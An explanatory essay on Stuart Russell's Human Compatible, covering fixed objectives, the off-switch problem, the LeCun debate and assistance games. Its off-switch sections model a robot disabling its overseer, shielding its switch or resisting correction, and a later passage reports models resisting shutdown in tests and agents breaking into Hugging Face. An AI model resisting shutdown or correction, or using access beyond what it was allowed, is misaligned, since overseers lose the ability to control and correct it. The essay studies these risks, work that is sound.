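# Stuart Russell's Human Compatible: the case against fixed objectives and the proposal of assistance games

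## The book and its argument against fixed objectives

*Human Compatible: Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* is a book for general readers by the British computer scientist Stuart Russell, published by Viking in October 2019. Russell argues that his field has built artificial intelligence (AI) on a mistaken idea of success, in which people give a machine a fixed objective and the machine pursues it. The more capable the machine, he argues, the more damage any mistake in the objective will do. He proposes building machines that start out uncertain about what people want.

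Russell, a professor at the University of California, Berkeley, spent decades teaching the foundations of AI that he attacks in *Human Compatible*. With Peter Norvig he wrote *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, the field's standard textbook, first published in 1995. In 1998 he pioneered inverse reinforcement learning, which means inferring what someone wants from how they behave. In 2016 he founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley with a grant of over $5.5 million from the Open Philanthropy Project, according to the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies.

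Russell's doubts go back to the 1995 textbook, which ended with a section called "What If We Do Succeed?" that reached no firm conclusion. He writes in *Human Compatible* that by 2013 he had come to think this was possibly the most important question facing humanity. That November he presented the idea to a mostly retired audience at a London art gallery, asking them to imagine that a superior alien civilisation had sent a message that it would arrive in thirty to fifty years. He said people would panic, yet they were hardly reacting to the prospect of superintelligent machines. The following April he published a similar warning with the physicists Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek.

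The book has ten chapters in three parts. Chapters 1 to 3 cover intelligence in humans and machines, 4 to 6 the problems that intelligent machines raise, and 7 to 10 Russell's remedy. Four appendices explain the techniques. Russell hoped that specialists would read the book too and rethink their assumptions. It was reissued in the UK on 28 September 2023 with an afterword on developments since the first edition (Center for Human-Compatible AI, *Human Compatible has been Reissued in the UK in 2023*, 2023).

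### Intelligence, and what was missing in 2019

In chapter 1, Russell complains that AI researchers had always aimed at human-level machines or better but had hardly considered what would happen if they succeeded. He answers colleagues who thought success too remote to worry about with a story from physics. On 11 September 1933, Ernest Rutherford told a meeting in Leicester that anyone hoping to get power from atoms was "talking moonshine". Leo Szilard read the newspaper report the next morning, went for a walk and thought of the nuclear chain reaction. A single case picked for effect is weak evidence of how often experts are wrong in this way, but it does show that an expert's claim that something is impossible can be a very poor guarantee of safety.

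Chapter 2 defines intelligence. On Russell's account, something is intelligent in so far as its actions, in the light of what it has sensed, can be expected to get it what it wants. Even the bacterium *E. coli* qualifies in a small way, since it swims for longer when it senses the glucose around it increasing. Russell traces the idea from Aristotle, who held that we deliberate about means and take the end as given, to the mathematics of gambling. Early theorists compared bets by their average winnings: a 5 percent chance of $100 is worth $5, and so beats a 20 percent chance of $10, which is worth $2. In the eighteenth century Daniel Bernoulli noticed that the rule breaks down for large sums. Few people would swap a certain $10,000,000 for a 1 percent chance of $1,000,000,100, although the gamble is worth a dollar more on average. Bernoulli's explanation was that people weigh *utility*, the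 usefulness of money to them, which grows more slowly than the money does. In the twentieth century John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that anyone whose preferences obey a few rules of consistency acts as if maximising expected utility. (One such rule is that whoever prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.)

AI researchers applied this account of human rationality to machines. The account treats goals as given, not as something reasoning produces. That does no harm when the reasoner is a person with their own goals, but a machine gets its goals from whoever programs it.

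Russell thought several conceptual breakthroughs were still needed before machines could reason like this about everything. The first was language and common sense. He gives a school test question about the best surface for a roller-skate race, which a machine can answer only if it already knows that people wear the skates. A machine needs knowledge to read but would get its knowledge largely from reading, so it was hard to see where it could begin. Rohin Shah, then a graduate student at Russell's centre, lists the other breakthroughs in a special issue of the *Alignment Newsletter*. One is cumulative learning, in which discoveries build on earlier discoveries as they do in human culture. Another is discovering levels of action. A person decides to write an essay, then a paragraph, and only much later which key to press, and a machine would have to find such levels for itself. The last is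 managing one's own thinking by deciding what is worth thinking about next. Russell did not believe that more computing power would fill these gaps, because faster machines would only reach the wrong answer sooner.

Russell was reluctant to predict when superintelligent AI would arrive, because there would be no clear threshold to cross, breakthroughs are unpredictable, and earlier predictions had gone badly. In 1960, for example, the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon expected machines to do any human work within twenty years. At a World Economic Forum meeting in 2015, Russell said, strictly off the record, that superintelligent AI would probably arrive in his children's lifetime. Within two hours the *Daily Telegraph* had published a story about "sociopathic" robots. In the book he estimates "say, eighty years", which he calls considerably more conservative than the typical AI researcher's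 estimate, since surveys pointed to the middle of the century.

Shah disagreed with the premise. He thought learning alone might produce powerful systems, without the breakthroughs on Russell's list, and he took this to be the working belief at OpenAI and DeepMind. In *If We Succeed*, an essay that restates the book's case, Russell (2022) still described the language understanding of current systems as "brittle and often parrot-like" and called for new concepts. Progress since then has been far faster than an eighty-year timeline would suggest. The case against fixed objectives does not depend on when powerful systems arrive, though an earlier arrival would leave less time to act on it.

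### The standard model

Russell uses the term *standard model* for the usual way of building AI, in which people supply a fixed objective and the machine optimises it. Several neighbouring fields use the same scheme, which is partly why he thinks it is so hard to replace.

| Field | What people supply | What the method does with it |
|---|---|---|
| Search and planning | A cost function and a test for the goal | Finds the cheapest sequence of actions that reaches the goal |
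| Reinforcement learning | A reward function and a discount factor | Learns the behaviour with the largest expected total of discounted rewards |
| Control theory | A cost function, typically a deviation from desired behaviour | Keeps the cost as low as possible |
| Statistics | A loss function, the price of a wrong prediction | Minimises the expected loss |
| Economics | The utility of individuals, the welfare of a group or the profit of a firm | Designs mechanisms and policies that maximise it |

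Reinforcement learning, or learning by trial and reward, shows the structure most clearly. A reward function assigns a number to each outcome. The machine tries to maximize the expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on are the rewards it collects over time and the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The formula includes no check on whether the rewards were the right ones.

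In a game of Go this hardly matters, because the rules state exactly what winning is and nothing outside the board is at stake. Russell considers the standard model the right choice wherever people can state their relevant objectives completely and correctly. He objects to its use in the open world, where he thinks people can almost never do that.

### From an incomplete objective to a loss of control

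The main argument, in Chapter 5, starts from the *King Midas problem*, in which a machine achieves exactly the objective it was given, but that objective was not what people really wanted. Midas asked that everything he touched turn to gold, and then his food and family turned to gold. The mathematician Norbert Wiener made the same point about machines in 1960, after seeing a checkers program learn to play far better than the man who wrote it. He warned that if we cannot interfere with a machine once it is running, we had better be sure that its purpose is the one we really desire.

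Russell uses a drive to the airport to show how hard it is to specify an objective completely. If a passenger tells a self-driving car to get there as fast as possible, a literal reading has it driving at 180 miles per hour. If the passenger adds the speed limit, the car accelerates and brakes as hard as it can, swerving through traffic to stay at the maximum. Each correction exposes something else the passenger cared about but had not mentioned. An optimiser gives no weight to whatever the objective leaves out, so it will give up any amount of it for the smallest gain in what the objective includes. The things left out therefore tend to end up at extreme values, rather than just a little worse than people would like.

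Leaving something out of an objective becomes more dangerous as machines become more capable. Wiener observed in 1964 that human weakness had so far shielded people from the full effects of their own folly, and Russell thinks this protection is disappearing. He imagines asking a superintelligent system to cure cancer as quickly as possible. Within weeks it has induced tumours in every living person, because that is the fastest way to run the trials. A second system, told to reverse the acidification of the oceans, finds a catalyst that does so but uses up a quarter of the oxygen in the atmosphere. David Leslie and Melanie Mitchell, who reviewed the book, doubted that a machine so foolish could count as intelligent. Self-driving cars fail locally, and engineers can find many of the failures in simulators or with a professional driver at the wheel, but there is no simulator for a system that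 acts on the whole world at once, and no second attempt if it fails.

Russell argues that people may not be able to switch such a machine off, which Alan Turing had suggested as a safeguard in 1951. A capable machine with a definite objective acquires *instrumental goals*, things it seeks only because they help with the main one. Staying switched on is the most obvious of these, since a robot cannot fetch the coffee when it is off, and the machine will seek it even if nobody builds in an instinct for self-preservation. Money, computing power, knowledge and better software are also useful for nearly any objective. Seeking better software can lead to the *intelligence explosion* that the mathematician I. J. Good described in 1965, in which machines design ever better machines. Russell grants that returns might diminish and the process could peter out. The main effect of an explosion would be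 to remove the time available for solving the problem.

The argument leads to what Russell calls the *gorilla problem*: whether humans can keep control of their future alongside machines much more intelligent than they are. Around ten million years ago, the ancestors of the modern gorilla produced the line that led to humans, and gorillas now survive only as far as humans allow. Machines might gain similar control over humans without force. One way to change people's behavior is to change their circumstances, with money or a gun, and another is to change what they expect and want. The second is much easier for a computer that spends hours a day with each person and supplies much of their information. Russell considers stopping research on general-purpose AI but rejects the idea because the expected profits are enormous and nobody knows in advance which equations to ban.

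These steps are not equally secure. Hardly anyone disputes that people cannot write down everything they care about, and it follows from what optimising means that a machine will sacrifice what its objective omits whenever doing so improves its score. Instrumental goals become dangerous only if the machine plans with a model of the world that includes itself and its off switch, and if more resources always help it meet its objective. Russell writes that the acquisition of resources "will continue without limit". That is easy to see for a machine told to maximise profit. It is less obvious for one given a single errand, although a machine designed to make success as certain as possible could always use more resources to raise the odds slightly.

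### The social media example

Russell's present-day example is the software that chooses what people see on social media. He says it typically maximises *click-through*, the probability that a user clicks on an item. It can do that by showing people what they already like, or by changing the people so that their clicks become easier to predict. Users with extreme political views are more predictable, he argues, so the software can raise click-through by moving users towards the extremes. It does this without any notion that humans exist. The consequences he lists include "the resurgence of fascism" and potentially the end of the European Union and NATO.

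Suppose a moderate article has a 10 percent chance of a click and doesn't change the reader's tastes. A partisan article has a 6 percent chance, but it shifts the reader's tastes so that every later partisan article has a 15 percent chance. Ten moderate articles yield 1 click on average, and ten partisan ones yield 0.06 + 9 × 0.15, or 1.41. Software that counts only the next click therefore picks the moderate article, while software that adds up clicks over time picks the partisan one. So the mechanism requires software that counts later clicks, and readers whose tastes change enough, and reliably enough, for the gain to be detectable despite random variation in clicks.

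Russell inferred this from how reinforcement learning works, not from a measured change in anyone's preferences. The inference has some basis, since Facebook has experimented with a form of reinforcement learning to manage its notifications, and such a method can in principle plan several steps ahead. But extreme material also attracts clicks immediately, so software that considers only the next click could fill a feed with it without changing anyone's preferences.

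The studies that the blogger Scott Alexander cites in *Book Review: Human Compatible* (2020) are evidence against the political claim. One found that social media use did not increase support for right-wing populism, and that people who used online media more were, if anything, less inclined to it. Alexander adds that correlations of this kind are weak evidence. Research on YouTube found that its recommendations did not tend to radicalise viewers and might do the reverse, but it covered only the algorithm then in use, and Alexander had heard people say that earlier versions were much worse. The results leave Russell's claim about the past unproved, without quite refuting it.

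Stanford HAI's *Your For You Algorithm Disagrees with You* reports on a more recent, Stanford-led study of the "For You" feed on X, formerly Twitter. The study found a mismatch between what the feed showed people and the values they said they held, and the mismatch grew as the algorithm got better at reading their behaviour. This is good evidence for a small King Midas problem, because people click without thinking and clicks are a poor stand-in for what they care about. The mismatch doesn't show whether the feed altered its users' preferences or made them more predictable. The internet can also become angrier for other reasons. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* traces many of its ills to software and human behaviour acting together, as when American politicians learned to be less civil because uncivil posts got more attention. Russell's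 example supports his premise that simple objectives miss what people value, but his more alarming claim, that the software changes its users' preferences, is still a conjecture.

### Deliberate misuse

In Chapter 4, Russell discusses harm from AI that does what its owner wants, including automated surveillance and blackmail, fake news and the manipulation of behaviour, lethal autonomous weapons, biased algorithms and job losses. He also worries about people becoming parts of systems they no longer understand, such as the warehouse worker who stands where the software tells her to. Writing in January 2020, Alexander found some of this overdrawn. He wrote that deepfakes (realistic forged videos) had been around for a couple of years and had led to little beyond pornography, and he could not see why a forged video of a president should be likelier to start a nuclear war than a forged memo.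 He had seen nobody show that algorithms are generally more biased than humans, and he thought the evidence did not suggest that automation was destroying jobs. These technologies have changed a great deal since then. He granted that the book acknowledges most of these objections, but thought a careless reader would miss them. He worried more that if researchers endorse every passing panic about AI, the public may not listen when they warn about the serious danger.

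### Reception

Most reviews were favourable. Ian Sample in the *Guardian* called it the most important book on AI that year, and Richard Waters in the *Financial Times* praised its "bracing intellectual rigour". James McConnachie in *The Times* found the technical parts too difficult and the philosophical ones too easy, but the whole "fascinating and significant". The book was longlisted for the Financial Times and McKinsey Business Book of the Year award. Two winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, endorsed it on the cover. Yoshua Bengio called it essential reading, and Judea Pearl wrote that it had made him "a convert to Russell's concerns". Pearl is just the kind of specialist Russell had hoped to reach, though cover endorsements are there to sell the book.

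Dihal (2020), reviewing the book for *Physics Today* in *Can artificial superintelligence match its hype?*, admired its clarity and jokes but objected to its emphasis. Dihal thought too many people were writing about superintelligence and too few about injustice done by algorithms already in use. Dihal agreed that some brilliant people should study the distant problem, but only "a few". Alexander had wanted less alarm about present harms, so the two reviewers made opposite criticisms of the same chapters.

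Alexander nonetheless recommended the book, largely for its tone. The best-known earlier work on the subject, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), had been openly strange. Alexander wrote that Russell's book "somehow makes risk from superintelligence not sound weird", and he could imagine his mother reading it and nodding along. He thought this was because Russell starts with harms that readers have already heard about and builds up from there, but this approach also made him nervous. He then wondered whether it was a technique at all, or whether Russell had simply written down how a cautious researcher came to be worried.

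## The view that the danger is overstated, and Russell's replies

Russell was defending the main argument of *Human Compatible* on Facebook twelve days before the book came out. On 26 September 2019, Yann LeCun posted a link to "Don't Fear the Terminator", an article he had written for *Scientific American* with the neuroscientist Tony Zador. LeCun directed AI research at Facebook and had shared the 2018 Turing Award with Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton. Russell, Bengio and others replied at length. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* (2019) is a transcript of the exchange. Instrumental convergence is the idea that very different objectives lead to the same intermediate goals.

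### The sceptics' case

LeCun and Zador argue that people confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate. Humans have both because they evolved as social animals. Orangutans are clever but mostly solitary, and LeCun points out that they show no such drive. Machines did not evolve, so on this view they would seek power only if somebody built that drive into them.

LeCun was unconvinced by the argument that a robot will protect itself because it can't fetch the coffee if it is dead. He thought this could matter only if people who could build superintelligent machines were foolish enough to give them idiotic objectives with no safeguards. He compared it to worrying about cars without brakes. He expected designers to include terms in the objective that penalise harm, and to add more as faults appeared. Societies already do this with laws, which change the incentives of people and companies.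 Machines should be easier to correct than people, since an engineer can rewrite a machine's objective directly. LeCun also saw nothing to fear in the AI of 2019, which learned its task in advance and then carried it out with no further regard to the objective, so it couldn't invent new strategies in the real world.

LeCun argued that if the safeguards failed, other machines could step in. He expected a machine built only to neutralise a rogue one to win every time, given similar computing power, because specialised machines beat general ones. Zador had made a similar suggestion, of armed "protector robots", which Russell called "frankly terrifying". LeCun answered that he meant something like a police force with jurisdiction over AI systems only. He also suggested that powerful AI could set the objectives of other AI, as happens in a generative adversarial network, where one neural network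 produces images and another learns to tell them from real ones. Bengio replied that the judging networks tend to be biased, and that training against a fixed judge doesn't work. A machine used to police other AI would also need an objective, which people could get wrong.

### The coffee-fetching robot

Russell answered with a toy model in which a robot gets a reward only for fetching coffee, a person nearby might switch it off, and the robot has a button that disables the person. He said that the best plan in this model always includes pressing the button, and that the robot needs no hatred, emotion or survival instinct to choose that plan.

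Suppose the robot gets a reward of 1 for fetching the coffee, and the chance that the person switches it off first is q. If the robot leaves the person alone, its expected reward is 1 − q. If it disables the person first, its reward is 1. Disabling the person is therefore the better plan whenever q is above zero.

One of LeCun's safeguards is a penalty c for disabling the person. That plan is then worth 1 − c, so the penalty prevents it only if c is larger than q. With q at 0.1, a penalty of 0.05 is too small, because 0.95 still beats 0.9, but a penalty of 0.2 is enough. Since q can never exceed 1, a penalty above 1 always prevents the action. To this extent LeCun is right that the fix is simple. But the penalty covers only the action the designer thought of. If the robot can lock the kitchen door instead, at no penalty, that plan is worth 1. Zador gave an example himself when he said that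 an all-powerful robot need not kill anyone, because it could put an impenetrable force field around its off switch. Russell replied that this was also one of the things he was trying to avoid.

Zador's better point was that attacking people is risky because they fight back. Suppose an attack fails with probability r, and the robot then doesn't get the coffee. Attacking is worth 1 − r, which beats leaving people alone only if r is smaller than q. A weak robot with r at 0.3 and q at 0.1 does better to leave people alone. But this protects people only while r is larger than q, and r falls as machines become more capable.

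LeCun's plan to correct objectives as faults appear has the same problem. If a new objective would stop the robot from fetching the coffee, then under the old objective the correction is as bad as being switched off, and the robot has just as much reason to prevent it. LeCun was right that a robot has no reason to protect itself once it has delivered the coffee, but people may need to correct it before then.

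LeCun and Russell each thought Facebook's history supported his view. LeCun said that the company had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier, and had dropped time spent in the app as a criterion about two years before. He saw this as ordinary engineering, in which people notice bad side effects and fix them. Russell replied that by putting the wrong objective into a system that reached billions of people, Facebook had done exactly what LeCun had said only the extremely stupid would do. The episode supports LeCun's view that people can correct such software, but also Russell's view that they can get the objective wrong the first time. It provides little evidence about a machine that could anticipate the correction, since Facebook's software couldn't.

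Bengio, who was in effect moderating, thought the disagreement came down to whether people can handle the gap between the objectives they give machines and what they value. He suggested that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9 percent probability of success, while Russell was not. Neither LeCun nor Zador had given a figure, but Bengio's illustrates how two people could agree on the odds and still disagree about the danger. A one in a thousand chance of killing eight billion people amounts to eight million deaths on average. Bengio himself worried that some person or company would release a dangerous system out of greed, whatever safeguards existed. He also worried that mistakes had stayed small and local only while the agents making them were weak, and that more powerful agents would leave less time to react.

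Alex Turner, who was then trying to prove mathematically that instrumental convergence exists, later called the debate "really, really confused". He complained that nobody had stated the right question. People should have been discussing how probable it is that seeking power is the best plan, given the machine's environment and the range of objectives it might have, or how probable it is that training produces power-seeking behaviour. Russell's robot shows only that seeking power is the best plan in one case. Zador came closest to Turner's question when he claimed that killing humans would almost never be optimal, but he gave no calculation. Turner also noted a slip in the article's summary line, since the fact that evolution produces a survival instinct doesn't mean nothing else can. He did grant LeCun and Zador one point, which was that because people choose the objective, it is fair to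 ask why they would choose one that rewards seeking power.

### Chapter 6 and the ten reasons

Russell deals with a much wider range of dismissals in chapter 6, "The Not-So-Great AI Debate". He says he has yet to see a reasonable objection to the view that badly designed superintelligent machines would be a serious risk. He collects the weakest attempts under the heading "Instantly Regrettable Remarks". One is that calculators are superhuman at arithmetic and haven't taken over the world.

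Russell had been collecting such remarks for years. His slides for a 2017 talk, *Provably Beneficial AI*, list ten "reasons not to pay attention" with a short answer to each. Rob Miles made a video of the ten, "10 Reasons to Ignore AI Safety". Shapira's *Rob Miles, Top AI Safety Educator* calls him the most popular AI safety educator on YouTube. The table pairs the reasons, as listed in the Artificial Intelligence Blog's *10 reasons to ignore AI safety*, with Russell's 2017 answers. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, a machine that can do any intellectual task a human can.

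| Reason to ignore AI safety | Russell's answer in 2017 |
|---|---|
| We will never make AGI | Rutherford dismissed atomic power the day before Szilard thought of the chain reaction |
| It is too soon to worry | If an asteroid were due in 2066, when exactly should people start worrying? |
| It is like worrying about overpopulation on Mars | It is more like spending billions on moving humanity to Mars with no plan for what to breathe |
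| AGI won't have bad goals unless humans put them in | A machine needs no fear of death, because death simply makes it hard to fetch the coffee |
| We should give AGI no explicit goals | People need to steer straight, not remove the steering wheel |
| Humans and AIs will work in teams | Teamwork is impossible without shared values |
| We cannot control research | People already refrain from genetically engineering humans |
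| You are against AI because you don't understand it | Turing, Wiener and Marvin Minsky were worried too |
| We will just turn it off | A superintelligent machine would have thought of that |
| Talking about risks is bad for business | Look at nuclear power, tobacco and global warming |

Miles's video brought the list to people who don't read textbooks or attend conferences. In *Is working on AI safety as dangerous as ignoring it?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, one viewer reports that the video's answers persuaded them to consider a career in AI safety. The viewer also worried that research on safe AI might speed up dangerous AI, a concern that isn't among the ten reasons. Someone replied that to do that, safety researchers would have to find something that thousands of well-funded colleagues never would. But even if those colleagues would eventually have found it, finding it sooner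 would leave less time to prepare.

In the book, Russell says he was surprised to find AI researchers claiming that their own goal was unattainable. In 2016 AI100, a long-running Stanford study of the field, reported that superhuman robots were probably not "even possible". Russell found no argument for this in the report and attributed the claim to tribalism, with researchers uniting to defend their field against what felt like an attack. In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* (2019), his magazine version of the chapter, he compares them to cancer biologists announcing that they had always known there would never be a cure.

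Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of *Wired*, made the subtler objection that intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" means nothing. Russell replies that chimpanzees probably have better short-term memory than people. By Kelly's reasoning it would be meaningless to call humans smarter than chimpanzees, yet chimpanzees survive only because humans let them. This answers Kelly well, but it doesn't show which abilities a machine would need to gain such an advantage over people. A machine might be far ahead in mathematics and still lack some of them.

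Russell argues that when to start work depends on how long a solution will take as well as on when the problem will arrive. If an asteroid were heading for Earth, nobody would wait until the year before impact to start work. The principle is sound, but astronomers know an asteroid's path and mass, and nobody knew nearly as much about superintelligent machines. Biologists' restraint over human gene editing shows that research can be controlled, though Russell is more cautious in the book than on his slide about whether the same could happen in AI.

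A second group accepts that there is a problem but expects it to be easy to solve. Some say we can "just switch off" a superintelligent machine, which Russell compares to saying we can beat the Go program AlphaGo by just putting stones on the right squares. Others would keep the machine in a box, cut off from the world, but Russell replies that a clever enough machine could probably find ways to affect the world anyway. Alexander, in *Book Review*, thought the book's own assumptions allowed a better answer. Russell expects nearly everyone to use AI for nearly everything, and a society could not keep all of that in a box any more than it could its electricity. Alexander summarizes the case against another proposal, merging with the machines, as "Sounds hard."

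The psychologist Steven Pinker argued, much as LeCun did, that only a "parochial alpha-male psychology" leads people to imagine robots taking over. Russell gives him the same reply. Others hope that a sufficiently intelligent machine would arrive at good goals by itself. Russell responds by citing the philosopher David Hume and Bostrom's *orthogonality thesis*, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. For example, making a self-driving car a better driver won't make it refuse to visit addresses divisible by 17.

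Pinker also trusted the "culture of safety in advanced societies" to remove serious risks. Russell answers that such a culture consists of people pointing out how things could fail, which is what he was doing. He adds that people who ignore a technology's risks can also lose its benefits, as happened with nuclear power. From 1991 to 2010, the world added about a tenth as much nuclear capacity each year as it had just before the Chernobyl accident. Rising costs also held nuclear power back, so the accident can't account for the whole fall.

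Russell aims his replies at people who think the risk is negligible. They do little to answer someone like Dihal, who thinks the risk is real but smaller than the risk from climate change or war.

### Leslie and Mitchell on common sense

Two prominent reviewers rejected the orthogonality thesis, or at least its application to machines as intelligent as those Russell had in mind. David Leslie, an ethicist at the Alan Turing Institute, struggled to see any intelligence in Russell's ocean-cleaning machine, and wrote in *Nature* that the book "fails to convince" that a second intelligent species will arrive. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist, argued in the *New York Times* that a machine could not have general intelligence without common sense, values and social judgment, and that these would restrain it. She also doubted that a machine could think as generally as a human and still keep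 a computer's speed and precision.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks had made a similar objection, and Russell's reply to him applies here too. Brooks thought any program clever enough to subvert society to achieve its goals would understand that it was causing problems for people. Russell agrees that it might understand this perfectly well, but says the understanding won't change its plan if those problems don't count in its objective. Whether Russell or Mitchell is right depends on whether a machine can learn what people value without coming to act on it.

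Today's AI offers some support to both sides. Language models learn from an enormous amount of human writing, and any good one can explain why a machine told to cure cancer shouldn't give everybody tumours. The literal-minded machine of Russell's examples therefore looks less likely than it did in 2019. But some models have resisted shutdown in tests. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026), by the independent evaluator METR, describes how OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. Systems with plenty of common sense can evidently still do things that their makers and the public don't want. The break-in also counts against LeCun's view that only remarkably foolish designers would build machines that misbehave like this. But it was far from a loss of control over the human future, and people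 did find out about it.

### Hanson, the eighty years and current forecasts

The economist Robin Hanson thought Russell was asking for too much too soon. Near the end of chapter 6, Russell quotes Alexander's joke that sceptics and believers alike want a couple of bright people to start on the preliminary problems and nobody to panic. In *Russell’s Human Compatible*, Hanson (2020) replied that Russell demands a huge and expensive change. He said AI and its neighbouring fields would have to give up simple fixed objectives, like those of a trading program that maximises profit, and build machines that work out everybody's preferences from everything people have ever done. Hanson overstates the demand a little, because Russell accepts fixed objectives where people can state them completely. But he is right that a couple of bright people could not do what Russell wants.

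Hanson's main objection was that nobody yet knew what advanced AI would look like. It might consist of many small services with narrow jobs, as the engineer Eric Drexler had suggested, none of which would act on the whole world. Hanson argued that engineers have nearly always waited for a fairly concrete design before working out how to prevent particular failures, and he compared Russell's warning to one about nuclear weapons in the year 1500. He thought it sensible to gather general resources and wait, because people would know a lot more a decade before advanced AI arrived.

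How good this advice was depends on when the decade began. Russell's "say, eighty years" pointed to about 2099, and he wrote in *Scientific American* that there were probably decades to plan. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects in its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026) that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027 unless people deliberately slow down. It puts the chance that AI beats top experts at virtually every task before 2028 at 35 to 65 percent. The researcher Ege Erdil expects much slower progress, but his median estimate for full automation, given in a debate hosted by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in November 2026, was 2040, still some sixty years earlier than Russell's date. On the first forecast, Hanson's decade of useful warning had begun before the book was published, while on Erdil's it has yet to begin.

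These are forecasts and could be wrong, as Herbert Simon's was, but what AI has already done shows that Russell's estimate was too long to plan by. *Live Science* reported in September 2026 that about 10,000 OpenAI agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics, in 88 hours. LeCun's remark that no AI system could pursue an objective with strategies of its own outside games and simple simulations was reasonable in 2019 but is now out of date. Hanson was right, though, that the systems that came would be hard to foresee in detail, and Russell had not expected language models to get so far.

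Some more recent sceptics accept most of this. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan call AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but argue that the pace of human and organisational change will largely determine its effects. They want to reform institutions and make society more resilient. Their position is stronger than the ones Russell mocked because it doesn't depend on AI staying weak.

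LeCun's view has changed little. In October 2024 he told the *Wall Street Journal* that the idea of AI soon becoming a danger to humanity was "complete B.S." Bengio has become much more concerned. In 2019 he said that machines beyond human control were "not for tomorrow" and that he wasn't afraid of the research challenges, though he liked Russell's idea of making machines uncertain about their objectives. In 2023, as he recalls in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* (Bengio, 2024), he joined other researchers in warning the public. By October 2026 he was urging people who put safety first to leave the leading AI companies.

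## Russell's remedy: machines that are uncertain about what people want

Chapters 7 and 8 of *Human Compatible* set out Russell's remedy, which Bengio liked in 2019. Russell keeps the old account of intelligence as acting to get what one wants, but he argues that machines, unlike people, are not entitled to pursue their own objectives and should pursue ours instead. Since nobody can write our objectives down completely, machines will have to pursue them without knowing exactly what they are.

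### The three principles

Russell restates his three principles for designing such machines in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, an essay that shares the book's subtitle:

1. The machine's only objective is to satisfy human preferences as fully as possible.
2. The machine starts out uncertain about what those preferences are.
3. Human behaviour is the ultimate source of information about them.

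The principle about the machine's objective rules out the machine having goals of its own. A robot built this way would protect itself only as far as its survival was useful to people. Russell uses "preferences" for everything a person cares about, over all possible futures, so the principle also rules out using stand-ins for preferences, such as clicks.

A machine that is uncertain about what people want would not pursue a goal single-mindedly, as the coffee robot does in Russell's debate with LeCun. If it were sure of its objective, it would learn nothing about that objective when somebody objected to its plan. It learns what people want from their behaviour, not from a list of values typed in by a programmer. It therefore treats a request for coffee as evidence about what somebody wants, and can weigh it against everything else it knows about them.

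Russell wrote the principles to guide designers. Although they may sound like Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, a machine needn't contain them as rules.

In the 1980s, AI researchers stopped assuming that a machine knows the exact state of the world or what its actions will do. Russell finds it unclear why most of them kept assuming that it knows its objective. One reason may be that uncertainty about an objective makes no difference to a machine that can never learn more about it. If an action is equally likely to be worth 30 or −10, such a machine will treat it the same as an action that is certainly worth 10. The uncertainty matters only when the machine can get more evidence while it is running.

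### Assistance games

Russell and three Berkeley colleagues had formalized this idea before he wrote the book, in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016). Inverse reinforcement learning was the obvious starting point, but a robot that adopted the wants it inferred would go wrong. After watching somebody drink coffee in the morning, it would conclude that coffee is good and want some for itself. The paper instead defines a game in which a human and a robot share one reward. Researchers now usually call this an *assistance game*.

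| Part of the game | Meaning | Link to the principles |
|---|---|---|
| S | The possible states of the world | |
| A_H and A_R | The actions open to the human and to the robot | The human's actions are the robot's evidence (principle 3) |
| T(s′ given s, a_H, a_R) | The probability of each next state, given the present state and both actions | |
| θ, from a set Θ | The human's preferences, which only the human knows | The robot is uncertain (principle 2) |
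| R(s, a_H, a_R; θ) | The reward, the same for both players | The robot works only for the human (principle 1) |
| P₀(s₀, θ) | The prior, or starting probabilities, for the first state and θ | The robot is uncertain (principle 2) |
| γ | The discount factor, as in reinforcement learning | |

The game starts with a randomly chosen first state and θ, and the human sees θ. In each round, both players see the state, act, and then see each other's action. The best pair of strategies is the one with the highest expected total of discounted rewards.

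In an assistance game, the robot learns what the human prefers (θ) because this helps it earn more of the shared reward, and the human has the same reason to teach it. Quanta Magazine (2020) was therefore not quite right to describe learning more about people's preferences as the new machine's only goal. A robot with only that goal might keep asking questions and never make the coffee.

The 2016 paper works through a small example in which Harriet, a human, and Robbie, a robot, make paperclips and staples. Harriet values a paperclip at t and a staple at 1 − t, and Robbie starts by treating every t from 0 to 1 as equally likely. Harriet makes two paperclips, one of each, or two staples. Robbie sees her choice and then makes 90 paperclips, 50 of each, or 90 staples.

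Suppose t is 0.49, so Harriet likes staples slightly better. If she were working alone, she would make two staples, worth 1.02, because one of each is worth only 1. But two staples would lead Robbie to make 90 more, worth 45.9, for a total of 46.92. If she makes one of each, Robbie makes 50 of each and the total is 51, so she gains about 4 overall by giving up 0.02 on her own work.

The same comparison gives Harriet's whole strategy. Two paperclips followed by 90 more are worth 92t, which beats the 51 from one of each followed by 50 more of each when t is above 51/92, or about 0.554. By symmetry, two staples are best when t is below 41/92, about 0.446. Between those values she makes one of each, whereas someone working alone would do so only if t were exactly 0.5. Robbie's replies fit this strategy. When Harriet makes one of each, Robbie can infer that t averages 0.5, so 50 of each, worth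 50, beats 90 of either, worth 45 on average.

Averaged over every possible t, the pair earn 51.5 if Robbie ignores what Harriet does, 69 if she works as though alone and he learns by watching, and about 69.3 if she teaches. So in this game nearly all the benefit comes from Robbie watching Harriet, and teaching matters only when she has no strong preference.

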